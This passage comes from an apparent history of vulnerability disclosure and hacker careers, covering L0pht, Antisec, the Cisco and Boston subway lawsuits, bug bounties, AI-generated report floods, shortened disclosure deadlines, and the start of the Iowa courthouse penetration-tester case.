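Gweeds described a cycle in which a hacker posts flaws to Bugtraq until people know his name, then gets a good job or money to start a company. He warns officials about the danger, and they give more money to the agencies that fight computer crime. Some of that money goes to his company as contracts, and some helps the police catch and jail other hackers. Gweeds's main example was L0pht, which had frightened the Senate and now, he said, had federal auditing contracts through @stake. He thought Black Hat frightened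 executives in much the same way, because they watched hackers demonstrate break-ins and went home ready to buy security products.

He also thought hackers were publishing exploits sooner to improve their résumés. Greene granted that this might be good for the public but regretted that it left less time for hackers who wanted to expose evidence of corporate wrongdoing, such as memos about unsafe products. He admitted that nobody knew how many such hackers there were.

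Angry letters followed. Greene's second article, which a reader copied into Slashdot's *L0pht And The FBI*, includes the reply from Chris Wysopal, who went by Weld Pond at L0pht. Gweeds had said that L0pht testified at the request of the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), an FBI unit. Wysopal answered that NIPC was two months old at the time, that L0pht hadn't yet spoken to anyone there, and that the invitation came from Senator Thompson. He added that L0pht had not asked for more police or longer sentences. The hearing supports that last point, since the group's main demand there was to make vendors liable. Gweeds also said L0pht had claimed it could get into any network in the country, but L0pht's famous claim was that it could make the internet unusable.

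Greene called the errors minor. He argued that a frightened Congress passes harsher laws whatever the witnesses ask for. This is a better argument than Gweeds's because it doesn't depend on a secret arrangement. Greene also alleged that L0pht members had been FBI informants. He said he had evidence but printed none of it, and L0pht declined to comment, so the allegation remains unproven. The FBI did recruit informants among hackers. In a case unrelated to L0pht, agents used the threat of jail to make one hacker spy on others at DEF CON in 1998, according to *Networker*, a column in the left-wing newspaper *Green Left*.

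Apart from the errors and the allegation, Gweeds had a reasonable complaint about incentives. People who sell protection gain when their customers are afraid, and the public couldn't check L0pht's 30-minute claim.

### The Antisec argument

A movement called Anti Security, or Antisec, had already attacked the first stage of Gweeds's cycle. Its members wanted hackers to stop publishing flaws altogether. Their argument, including the version that later supporters gave in 2009, ran as follows:

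1. A researcher publishes a working exploit. Unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, download it and break into machines that nobody has patched.
2. The break-ins frighten the owners of other machines.
3. Security companies sell those owners firewalls, antivirus software and audits.
4. The researcher becomes known and gets a job at one of these companies, so other researchers have a reason to publish too.

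An anonymous policy on the Anti Security website, archived in 2001, used an invented example to argue against publishing exploits. A hacker finds a flaw in BIND, a program that servers use to look up internet addresses, writes an exploit and shows it to a few trusted friends. If he wants fame, he warns the vendor, waits five days and posts the exploit to Bugtraq. Even if a patch is ready by then, few administrators install it, and script kiddies break into hundreds of thousands of machines. If he cares about security, he tells only the vendor. If he follows Antisec, he tells nobody beyond his friends, and the flaw remains for years, "causing little or no damage at all".

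This shows a weakness in the policy. Its author accepted that someone serious about security would report the flaw, but he was also happy for hackers to keep flaws for pleasure. Those hackers had to tell the vendor only if the exploit leaked.

The policy was to limit leaks by sharing exploits only with people one trusts completely. This is hard in a group. As an invented example, if each of ten friends has a 5 percent chance of leaking an exploit in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

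Antisec's argument about script kiddies was better supported, since attacks rose sharply after disclosure in Symantec's data. The Organization for Internet Safety also wanted to keep exploits from the public, as dki reported in *Group Releases Anti-Disclosure Plan*. But its member companies wanted the flaws reported and fixed, while Antisec was content to leave them open.

The main objection to Antisec is that hackers would still trade unpublished exploits privately, which would give a small circle control over many machines, as Cance Consulting (2009) pointed out on the Full Disclosure mailing list in *Re: AntiAntiSec / Endgame*. Antisec's founding statement, copied on the site ush.it, called this fear a misconception. It compared exploits to munitions, which governments don't let people export freely. It also argued that leading groups already kept their exploits to themselves, citing dates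 in the code that were often months or even years before its release. This is poor reassurance, because it means those groups had months or years to break into machines that nobody knew how to defend.

Some sympathizers wanted the power to stay with a few people. In *true hacker apostasy* (2002), an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, one of them praised secrecy for "forcing all the stupid people to stay stupid". The other writer had a more sympathetic complaint, that penetration testers made their money with tools and information that hackers and free-software authors had produced without pay. He claimed that one very large corporation had an internal auditing tool whose checks came almost entirely from such people. He didn't name the corporation, so nobody can check this, but consultants certainly did use free tools. Secrecy would have stopped companies from profiting, but it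 would also have kept the tools from administrators who couldn't afford a consultant.

A few people who shared Antisec's views attacked security professionals, broke into their accounts and published their private messages. *White-Hat Hate Crimes on the Rise* (McWilliams, 2002) quoted the security analyst Mark Loveless, who said the attackers held an extreme version of a view shared by many disillusioned hackers. The attacks didn't surprise him, because he thought the industry was feeding off hackers and spreading fear.

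In 2009 a group using the Anti-Sec name replaced many of the pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with its manifesto. According to Dark Reading's *'Anti-Sec' Group Hacks Popular Image Site, Demands Changes In Security Research* (2009), the group threatened to destroy everyone who supported full disclosure. WeLiveSecurity's *Orwell double think and anti sec* (2009) replied that people who disrupted a legitimate service to publicize a manifesto were behaving just like the script kiddies they condemned.

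### Phrack against military recruitment

Antisec said little about who should benefit from secret exploits. In 2006 a subscriber to the Full Disclosure mailing list gave the movement's argument a political purpose. He asked hackers to consider whether other people needed a trick more than the hackers needed credit for finding it, and warned that publishing it would also teach it to the police.

*Lines in the Sand*, an anonymous article written in 2011 and published in Phrack in 2012, called for hackers to shun anyone who worked for the military, the police or their contractors. It argued that the underground had spent years mocking corporate consultants while tolerating people who helped governments attack computers. The article also argued that the Pentagon couldn't have built its offensive capabilities without hackers, so hackers shared responsibility for how the Pentagon used them. It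 saw a double standard in the fact that teenagers who broke into important systems risked prison, while governments did the same on a larger scale and kept it secret.

His best evidence was a set of stolen emails showing that HBGary Federal, a security contractor, had suggested attacks on WikiLeaks, the site that publishes secret documents, to find out who was leaking to it. The company had also looked into software for running many fake social media accounts for the US military. Hackers who took such work would be helping a government against its critics, which is a more serious charge than getting rich.

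The author used Mudge's career, from teenage hacker to consultant to Pentagon official, as an example of what not to do. He was particularly worried about hackerspaces, shared workshops that often struggled to pay their rent, because DARPA's money might draw their members into military research. He appears to have confused Cyber Fast Track with CINDER, another program Mudge ran. But the government could use research done under Cyber Fast Track, so a hacker who objected to the military's aims had good reason to refuse the money.

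The essay is weaker on whom hackers should trust instead. It repeats an estimate, not backed by any published count, that a quarter of American hackers were FBI informants. It also praises LulzSec, a small group that had attacked the CIA's website and the Senate's computers. But LulzSec's leader, Hector Monsegur, had begun working for the FBI in June 2011, as TechCentral reported after his role became public. By the time Phrack published the essay in April 2012, federal officers had arrested several people Monsegur had worked with, including Jeremy Hammond, whose arrest in Chicago is described in *The Rise and Fall of Jeremy Hammond* (2012).

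### Moussouris's reply

Katie Moussouris responded to the complaints about selling out by telling Decipher that hacking had lost some of its purity in exchange for opening careers to many people. She said the "incredible opportunities" came first in penetration testing and later in bug bounties.

She joined @stake a year or two after L0pht did because she missed talking to her friends about tools and techniques. Kingpin remembers that L0pht's members "went in as a group, and left as individuals", and says the company destroyed the companionship she was looking for.

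Moussouris is hardly neutral, having built a successful career in the industry, and nobody has counted the people who gained lawful work this way. Still, hackers in the 1980s had told Denning they wanted to do the same work legally and for pay, and by 2002 many could. For someone facing prison for exploring a computer, this mattered more than whether the underground stayed pure. But her reply doesn't address the Phrack author's objection to what some of the lawful jobs were for.

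### Ranum's case against hiring intruders

Marcus Ranum thought many of those jobs should never have existed. He was chief technology officer of Network Flight Recorder, a security company, and had written a book with Dan Geer of @stake. In 2000, he wrote in *the network police blotter*, his column for the computing association USENIX, that he used to believe black hats who changed sides had seen the error of their ways. He had since decided that most did it because they could "make a ton of money" while doing much the same things as before.

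Ranum objected to three practices in particular. Audit firms paid six-figure salaries to "ethical hackers" known mainly for their criminal records. Engineers at security companies spent their free time writing the attack tools their employers sold protection against. And conferences taught people to break into systems because the classes sold out. Ranum printed an email from a stranger who had been caught seven times and wanted advice on a career in hacking. It was only one email, but it suggests that the hiring led some young people to think break-ins led to jobs.

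Ranum proposed a code of ethics with eight rules. Security practitioners would renounce past crimes, give criminals no help, and never distribute attack tools or teach anyone to compromise a system. They would report flaws to vendors, and if a vendor behaved irresponsibly, they could warn users without giving exploitable details. They would hire former criminals only if they were certain those people followed the code. His own company hired none. He admitted in a footnote that as a student he had written a program to hide himself on a university computer so he could play a forbidden game.

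The argument for hiring people with proven skill is that a client who wants to know whether intruders can get in needs someone who can do what intruders do. Ranum's code would have made such people hard to train, because someone has to teach them to compromise systems and give them tools. It would also have kept administrators from getting L0phtCrack. Most of L0pht's members had done ordinary technical work for years, so their employers weren't relying on a criminal record as proof of skill.

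Ranum was more persuasive about people whose only qualification was breaking in. Defacing a website shows that its owner left it vulnerable, but it is little evidence that the intruder can protect one or keep a client's secrets. Middleton (2002) interviewed an 18-year-old called Splurge, whose group had defaced websites for one month in 2001. Within a year he was a consultant selling protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic. Ranum wanted a change of heart, but Splurge said he had quit partly because rival hackers informed on each other to the FBI.

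The argument for hiring convicted hackers for their skills also weakened as people found lawful ways to learn. Capture-the-flag contests let hackers prove themselves by breaking into machines with the owners' permission. By 2011, according to the Phrack article, a student group at West Point, the US Army's academy, was teaching remote intrusion. Employers could find skilled people without convictions, though this doesn't justify Ranum's lifetime ban on people who had stopped breaking the law.

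### What the opponents got wrong and right

Ranum expected victims to start suing intruders within a year. He predicted that the lawsuits would peak in five years and also target websites that distributed exploits, while the police became less important. This wave of lawsuits did not come, and criminal prosecution remained the main danger for hackers. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened researchers over an exploit, but *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce* (Zetter, 2002) reported that the two sides soon made peace. Ranum also warned toolmakers that signing their work might lose them a job one day, but by 2011 DARPA was asking applicants to list the tools they had released.

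Congress passed a harsher law, as Greene had predicted. The day after Gweeds's talk, the House of Representatives voted for a bill that Phrack reported under the headline "Life sentence for hackers". It became law that November and allowed life imprisonment for causing or attempting to cause death through a computer attack. But the House voted four years after L0pht's testimony and ten months after the September 11 attacks, which are a likelier cause than the testimony.

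Antisec's supporters in 2009 promised that mayhem would make the industry reform and abandon full disclosure. Researchers did become more willing to give vendors time to fix flaws, but this came mainly through deadlines and payments, and they still publish. The sympathizer who complained about unpaid work in 2002 was closer to the truth. He wanted the industry to crumble but expected it to survive because fear sells so well. Coleman and Goerzen, in *Anti Security*, now describe it as booming. In an article that the Daily Herald carried, L0pht's Space Rogue said there was far more money and awareness, "but the same problems are still there". This fits Gweeds's suspicion that companies profit from insecurity without ending it, although the problems might have been worse without those companies.

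The Phrack author correctly predicted more arrests and more spending on defense, but Congress did not pass the mandatory minimum sentences he feared. He also asked what would happen if the government offered to hire hackers and nobody came. Cyber Fast Track was already taking applications when Phrack printed the question, and it received plenty.

Eric Hines, who ran a small security firm, told McWilliams in 2002 that the people attacking his colleagues would one day have mortgages to pay and would end up in the security industry because that was what they were good at. Nobody has traced what became of most of them, but Monsegur, who led the group that Phrack's author admired, later became a penetration tester.

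## From legal threats to paid bug reports

In July 2005 a security researcher resigned so he could describe a flaw in public, and his former employer took him to court the same day. Within about ten years, large companies and the US government were paying hackers for the same kind of information and giving them written permission to look for it.

### Michael Lynn and the Cisco routers

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), one of the companies in Microsoft's 2001 disclosure plan. He was due to speak at Black Hat about routers made by Cisco, whose machines directed most internet traffic. According to CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, a Princeton University blog post, he had found a way to turn a buffer overflow into full control of a router. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold, and the excess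 overwrites the memory next to it. This often just crashes the machine, but an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the machine run his own instructions. Lynn told the audience that a router was a bigger prize than a PC because whoever took it over controlled the network, Tech Monitor (2005) reported.

Cisco persuaded ISS to cancel Lynn's talk two days beforehand. Cisco employees tore his paper out of every printed copy of the conference proceedings, and ISS told him to speak about something else. He resigned and gave the original talk. Schneier (2005), in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, quoted him telling the audience that he was about to get sued and saying "bring it on". Lynn closed by pointing the audience to his résumé and asking for a job.

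Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat that Wednesday for copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). They argued that Lynn had obtained the information illegally by reverse engineering, or taking apart a finished program to work out how it operates. He settled within a day. *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord* (Messmer, 2005) reported that he had to return any disassembled Cisco code and never discuss the material again. Black Hat spent more than three months with lawyers before the two companies dropped their case against it.

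Cisco said in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) that it acted because Lynn and Black Hat had gone outside the established process, not because someone had identified a flaw. But according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*, Cisco had been shipping a fix since April, so the flaw was not made public before the company was ready. Cisco had a better argument against disclosing the technique, since an attacker might combine it with other flaws in the same software.

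Lynn's job probably made him easier to sue. TaoSecurity's *Mike Lynn Settles* (2005) pointed out that a hacker called FX had spoken at Black Hat in 2002 and 2003 about attacking Cisco routers, and had published an exploit, without legal trouble. FX belonged to an independent German group, while Lynn had done his research for a company that dealt with Cisco and could claim rights in his work. Lynn found another job within months, at Cisco's competitor Juniper.

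### The Boston subway case

Three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to speak at DEF CON on August 10, 2008, about flaws in the tickets and cards of Boston's subway. Their publicity promised free rides for life. Two days before the talk, the subway's operator, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), sued them. According to AP's *Court blocks subway hack showing* (2008), the MBTA complained that the students had offered to show others the attacks before it could fix the flaws. The students had met transit police and an FBI agent earlier that week, but that left the MBTA only a few days to repair its fare system before the talk.

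The MBTA wanted the court to stop the students from even saying publicly that someone had compromised the system's security, according to the Digital Media Law Project. On Saturday, August 9, Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was on weekend duty, issued a narrower temporary order. It barred the students from providing any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system, as quoted in JOLT Digest's *Mass. Bay Transp. Auth. v. Anderson*.

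Those words resemble a clause in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids transmitting a program, information, code or command that damages a computer. Congress wrote the clause with things like viruses in mind. The MBTA argued that a conference talk was also a transmission. On August 19 another judge, George O'Toole, found that this argument was unlikely to succeed and refused to extend the order. *A legal setback for Charlie* (Silverglate, 2008) called the ruling a victory for free speech, but DEF CON had ended nine days earlier.

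The order didn't keep much secret either. DEF CON's attendees already had copies of the slides, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. The MBTA had also put the students' confidential report on the flaws into the public court file. It had accused the students of riding without paying, which Anderson denied. By the end of the year the two sides had settled, and the students had agreed to help the MBTA secure its system.

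Researchers acting in good faith could face claims like these because most of the relevant laws depend on permission and ownership, not motive. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the owner of a computer can sue someone who enters it without authorization, even if the intruder only wanted to report a hole. Taking a program apart can lead to copyright and trade secret claims, and employees and customers have often signed contracts that forbid it. A company could also stop a talk without winning its case, because a talk has a fixed date and a temporary order can block it before a court decides whether the claim is sound. Lynn and the students were lucky to get the same experienced lawyer, Jennifer Granick, on short notice.

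### Brokers and "no more free bugs"

As early as October 1995, Netscape offered cash to people who found serious security flaws in a test version of its web browser, and merchandise for lesser bugs. Hardly any companies copied it for years. In 2004, Mozilla, which had taken over Netscape's code, started paying $500 for each serious flaw.

Meanwhile, brokers had begun buying flaws in other companies' products. iDefense, a security company, started its program in 2002, and TippingPoint, which made equipment for blocking network attacks, announced the Zero Day Initiative in the summer of Lynn's talk. A hacker sent TippingPoint the details of a flaw, its staff checked them and made an offer, and if the hacker accepted, TippingPoint told the vendor for free. It made its money from customers, whose equipment it could update to block attacks on the flaw before the vendor had a patch. Hackers got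 paid without having to deal with the vendor's lawyers, but everyone who wasn't a TippingPoint customer had to wait for the patch.

Governments paid more, but hackers found them hard to sell to. Charlie Miller, the former NSA employee who sold an exploit for $50,000, described the experience in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007). He had no list of prices or buyers. The official he dealt with told him to name a figure and accepted it immediately, so Miller suspected that he had asked too little. A seller also had to convince the buyer that an exploit worked without revealing how, because a buyer who knew would no longer need to pay. A patch could also make an exploit worthless at any time, and Microsoft patched a PowerPoint flaw while Miller was still trying to sell it.

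In March 2009 Miller and two other researchers, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, announced at a security conference in Vancouver that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". They argued that vendors paid their own testers and should pay outsiders for the same work. Vendors could reply that nobody had asked the outsiders to do it, and that demanding money for information about a flaw sounds like extortion. A public price list largely solves this problem, because the company makes the offer first.

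In January 2010, Google publicly offered to pay for flaws in Chromium, the code behind its browser, and that November it extended the offer to its websites. The top reward was at first $1,337, after the hackers' spelling of "leet", or elite. Microsoft didn't pay for bug reports until June 2013. Katie Moussouris, who had come to Microsoft from the same Boston hacker scene as L0pht, had noticed that researchers often waited until a product was on sale and then sold its flaws to brokers. Microsoft therefore paid for flaws that brokers weren't buying, in a test version of Internet Explorer. It also offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' built-in defenses, well above what the government had paid Miller.

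### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department tried offering bounties for bugs in five of its public websites. The 24-day pilot, called Hack the Pentagon, ran on HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. Participants had to register and, according to *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities* (Lemos, 2016), pass background checks. The first bug report arrived after 13 minutes.

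| Hack the Pentagon | |
|---|---|
| Registered participants | 1,410 |
| Participants who sent at least one report | more than 250 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid reports of separate flaws | 138 |
| Total cost | $150,000 |
| Share paid to hackers | about half |

Most of these numbers come from a Department of Defense document, but the number of people who reported something comes from an account by Ash Carter, the defense secretary, on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. Each valid flaw cost the Pentagon about $1,090, of which the hackers received about $540. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, a report by USDS, the government's own technology service. That estimate came from the program's sponsor, and the comparison is imperfect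 because an audit firm agrees to examine a whole system, while bounty hunters look wherever they expect to find something.

Nearly nine in ten reports were invalid or duplicates. HackerOne filtered them out, work that the department said would normally take hundreds of hours.

The hackers needed permission as well as payment, because breaking into military computers without permission was illegal. The Defense Department therefore authorized the testing in advance and set limits on who could test, which sites they could test and when. A participant who moved on to another military system would have lost this protection. In 2017 the drone maker DJI offered a bounty without first settling what legal protection researchers would have. It offered the researcher Kevin Finisterre $30,000 for his findings, then sent him a letter raising the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He turned down the money and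 published his account.

### The 2022 charging policy

Carter also wanted a permanent policy making clear that hackers who reported flaws in the department's systems were acting legally. In November 2016 the department published one that let anyone test its public websites, without pay. It promised not to sue people who followed the rules or recommend their prosecution, and to speak up for them if someone else took legal action. This kind of promise is called a safe harbor. In 2017 the Justice Department published advice on writing similar policies, and in 2020 the government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt them.

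All these policies required the computer's owner to have agreed to the testing. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, even if the owner hadn't agreed. To qualify, a researcher must have entered the computer only to test, investigate or fix a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then tries to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

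The policy would not have helped Lynn or the MIT students, who faced civil suits, because it restrains only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still charge researchers under state law, and companies can sue them over contracts, copyright or trade secrets. The Justice Department can also change the policy without asking Congress, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. Belgium wrote firmer protection for researchers into law in 2023, but they must notify the authorities promptly and can't publish without permission.

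### What bounties cost and whom they pay

David Wagner, the Berkeley researcher who had discussed Windows passwords with Mudge in 1997, later co-wrote the first careful study of what bounties cost. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Paid over three years | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
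| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

The study compared the cost of each program, about $190,000 a year, with the cost of one member of a browser's security staff. In each case the bounty hunters together found more flaws than the company's most productive employee. But the comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who checked the reports. It also covers only finding flaws, while an employee might spend the year redesigning the browser so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. Wagner and his colleagues recommended bounties to other vendors, and their figures support adding bounties to the work of a security staff but not replacing the staff with bounties.

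Bounties are cheap partly because companies pay only for success. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022), a report for the research institute Data & Society, compared bounty hunting to gig work. Hunters aren't paid for weeks in which they find nothing, or for a flaw that someone else reported first. The company that pays them also decides whether their flaw counts and how serious it is. Most hunters earn little, though a few earn a great deal.

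Hack the Pentagon had the same pattern. More than 1,100 of the people who registered never sent a report. One hacker earned $15,000, according to Claims Journal (2016). That was about a fifth of the total payout, and the remaining $60,000 comes to about $240 for each of the other people who reported something. This is poor pay, but some of them probably wanted practice and something to put on a résumé, as Bugtraq's contributors had. A hacker with no degree and no contacts could start without asking anyone for a job, which L0pht's members could not have done in 1992.

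### Uber's $100,000 payment

In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded a six-figure sum. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the company's bounty program, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission only days before. Uber did not tell the commission or the people affected until a year later, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach.

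In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Many security executives feared that the case would make it risky to decide on any difficult bounty payment. But prosecutors had charged Sullivan with hiding the breach from investigators and had not treated paying hackers as a crime in itself.

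Sullivan argued on appeal that Uber's agreements with the hackers had authorized what they did, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this in 2025, because a company can't authorize a break-in after it has happened. A bounty's rules protect a hacker who reads them first and stays within them.

### Floods of machine-written reports

The people who designed bounty programs assumed that finding a plausible flaw took work. By 2025 anyone could ask a language model to write a convincing report. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a program pays $500 for a real flaw and one in 20 machine-written reports is valid. Each report is worth $25 on average to its sender, who may have spent a few minutes on it. If checking a report takes an hour, the software's maintainers spend 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find.

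The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, were getting more and more worthless reports. Their bounty had started in 2019, and curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that it had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. LWN, a news site about free software, described his attempts to stop the worthless reports. When he required senders to declare whether they had used AI, they admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they came back under new names. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The project announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it would stop paying for reports at the end of January.

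Worthless reports soon stopped being a problem, but others kept coming. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Almost all of them involved AI, and about 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI. Ending the bounty had removed the reason to send worthless reports, but the models improved at the same time, so we can't tell from curl's experience alone how much each contributed. Ng, in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, found that several bounty companies saw AI-assisted reports surge in February, when more capable models came out.

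Good reports are also a burden, because someone has to fix the flaws they describe. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl now got more than one report a day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. None of the flaws found in curl in the past few years had been worse than medium severity.

Other programs struggled to keep up. In March HackerOne announced in a policy notice that it was pausing the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid over $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in widely shared software. The fund had given 80 percent of its rewards for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them, which made less sense once flaws became easy to find. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a popular programming platform that had relied on the fund, according to its notice *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. In July GitHub,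 which hosts much of the world's code, split its bounty into a public and a private program, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quoted the company as saying that most of the automated submissions were invalid.

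Companies still offer bounties, however. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Google kept its main program open even though it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more so that other people and their AI agents can learn from them. High rewards for rare flaws still make sense if AI mostly finds common ones, but no one knows how long that will last.

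Some companies have made reporting harder or more expensive. Ng described a software project, Firedancer, that makes researchers destroy one unit of the cryptocurrency SOL for every report they want considered for payment. HackerOne now checks researchers' identities before they can submit anything, and its AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. These measures should reduce the flood of reports, but they make bounties less useful to beginners with no money or reputation. Identity checks are a particular problem for people who would rather use a handle, as most hackers did in the 1990s.

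### Shorter deadlines

AI also weakened the case for keeping a reported flaw secret for 90 days, which depended on attackers being unlikely to find it in that time. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quoted a programmer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw even though he knew only roughly what it was about, so even a vague warning is dangerous. Project Zero's early notices, introduced in Willis (2025), name the affected product. That reveals less than the programmer knew, but attackers can use it to decide where to point their agents.

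On November 13, 2026, Google's Project Zero replaced its policy of giving developers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. It now publishes flaws a fixed number of days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions such as flaws attackers are already using. Three days later, Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in other people's software, shortened its own disclosure deadlines.

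| Policy | Time before publication | Technical details after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | Held back for 30 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | No separate delay |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | No separate delay |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | No separate delay |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Held back for 45 days |
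| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Held back for 30 days |

Project Zero's new rule rewards vendors that fix flaws quickly. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 10 has 80 days to get the patch to users before Project Zero publishes the details, up from 30 under the old rule, while a vendor that takes 89 days has only one day. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explained that the old delay after a patch no longer protected anyone, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing details.

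Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argued for shorter deadlines for the same basic reason as Silvanovich, that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Neither gave a rate that could be compared with the 2017 studies, which found that other people independently discovered about 6 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. Google's fifteenfold increase in duplicates also suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common, but some of that increase must come from the growth in reports.

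In the toy model of disclosure, a shorter deadline helps most when attackers are likely to know about a flaw already. Moving from 90 days to 30 cuts the expected harm from 3*p* to *p*, where *p* is the chance that they know. But each vendor that misses the deadline by a month adds 10 units of harm, because the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. The shorter deadline therefore does more harm than good once it makes an extra 4 percent of vendors late if *p* is 0.2, or an extra 16 percent if *p* is 0.8. Project Zero's vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, so many would miss a 30-day deadline at that pace. This supports Silvanovich's decision to phase in the shorter deadline. Vendors had warned her that those unable to meet an immediate cut might stop trying.

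They may get faster with AI's help. TechRadar reported that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September. But it also reported a test by the security company 1Password in which about half of the AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The models did better with more background on the software, which its maintainers would have to supply.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic has promised to send suggested patches where it can and to agree on a pace with maintainers before reporting many flaws at once. Curl's maintainers had already announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that they would accept no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the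 break had been one of the project's best decisions. Under the rule planned for 2028, Project Zero would publish a flaw it reported on July 1 before curl's maintainers started reading reports again on August 3.

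## Certificates, accreditation and the arrested penetration testers

Bug bounty programs publish their permission to test, but penetration testers get theirs in a private contract. In September 2019, two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were jailed in Iowa even though they were carrying a signed copy of their permission. Iowa's courts had hired their employer, the Colorado security company Coalfire, to test the courts' security. The sheriff who had them arrested objected mainly that the courts had no right to let anyone into a county building. A professional certificate would not have resolved his objection, although the security industry had been issuing certificates for 25 years.

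### What the contract allowed

A physical penetration test looks like a burglary, so testers need paperwork. Above the Law's *How a Physical Security Assessment of an Iowa Courthouse Broke the Legal* (2019) recommended a master agreement, a statement of work and a letter of permission. Together, these should state which methods the client allows, when the test will happen and who pays if something goes wrong.

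Coalfire had documents of this kind. Most of the details about them and the arrest come from *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which is one side's account but cites sworn testimony and police video. A service order listed the work, and rules of engagement set out the methods and hours. Three court employees signed what testers call a "get out of jail free" letter, for the testers to show anyone who stopped them. The courts asked Coalfire not to warn the local police, because they wanted to see how the buildings' security worked without preparation.

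According to Associated Press' *Iowa* (2019), the contract was worth $75,000 and named the Dallas County Courthouse, in Adel, as a target. After the arrests, the state said it had hired Coalfire to test only electronic access to records. It then released the contract, which described a physical test of buildings but was much less clear about how and when the testers could get in.

| Question | In the testers' favor | Against them |
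|---|---|---|
| How could they enter? | They could pick locks | They could not force doors open |
| When? | "During the day and evening" | From 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain Time, with approval needed outside those hours |
| Where? | The courthouse was on the list, with no areas excluded | Court officials had meant only the areas they controlled |

The contract also used the wrong time zone, since Iowa is on Central Time. The police arrived at about 12:30 a.m., which was 11:30 p.m. in the contract's time zone and arguably still evening.

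Coalfire based the contract on one it had used in 2015, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). Court officials told the senators they had expected testers to sit at an open desk or follow an employee through a staff door, and to use lockpicks only inside court areas. Someone had told Coalfire in 2015 that the courts didn't control the courthouses, but nobody could confirm that anyone had repeated this in 2019.

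### The arrest in Adel

The first nights went well. The testers got into the state's Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines and left a business card on a desk. A court employee emailed the next morning to congratulate them.

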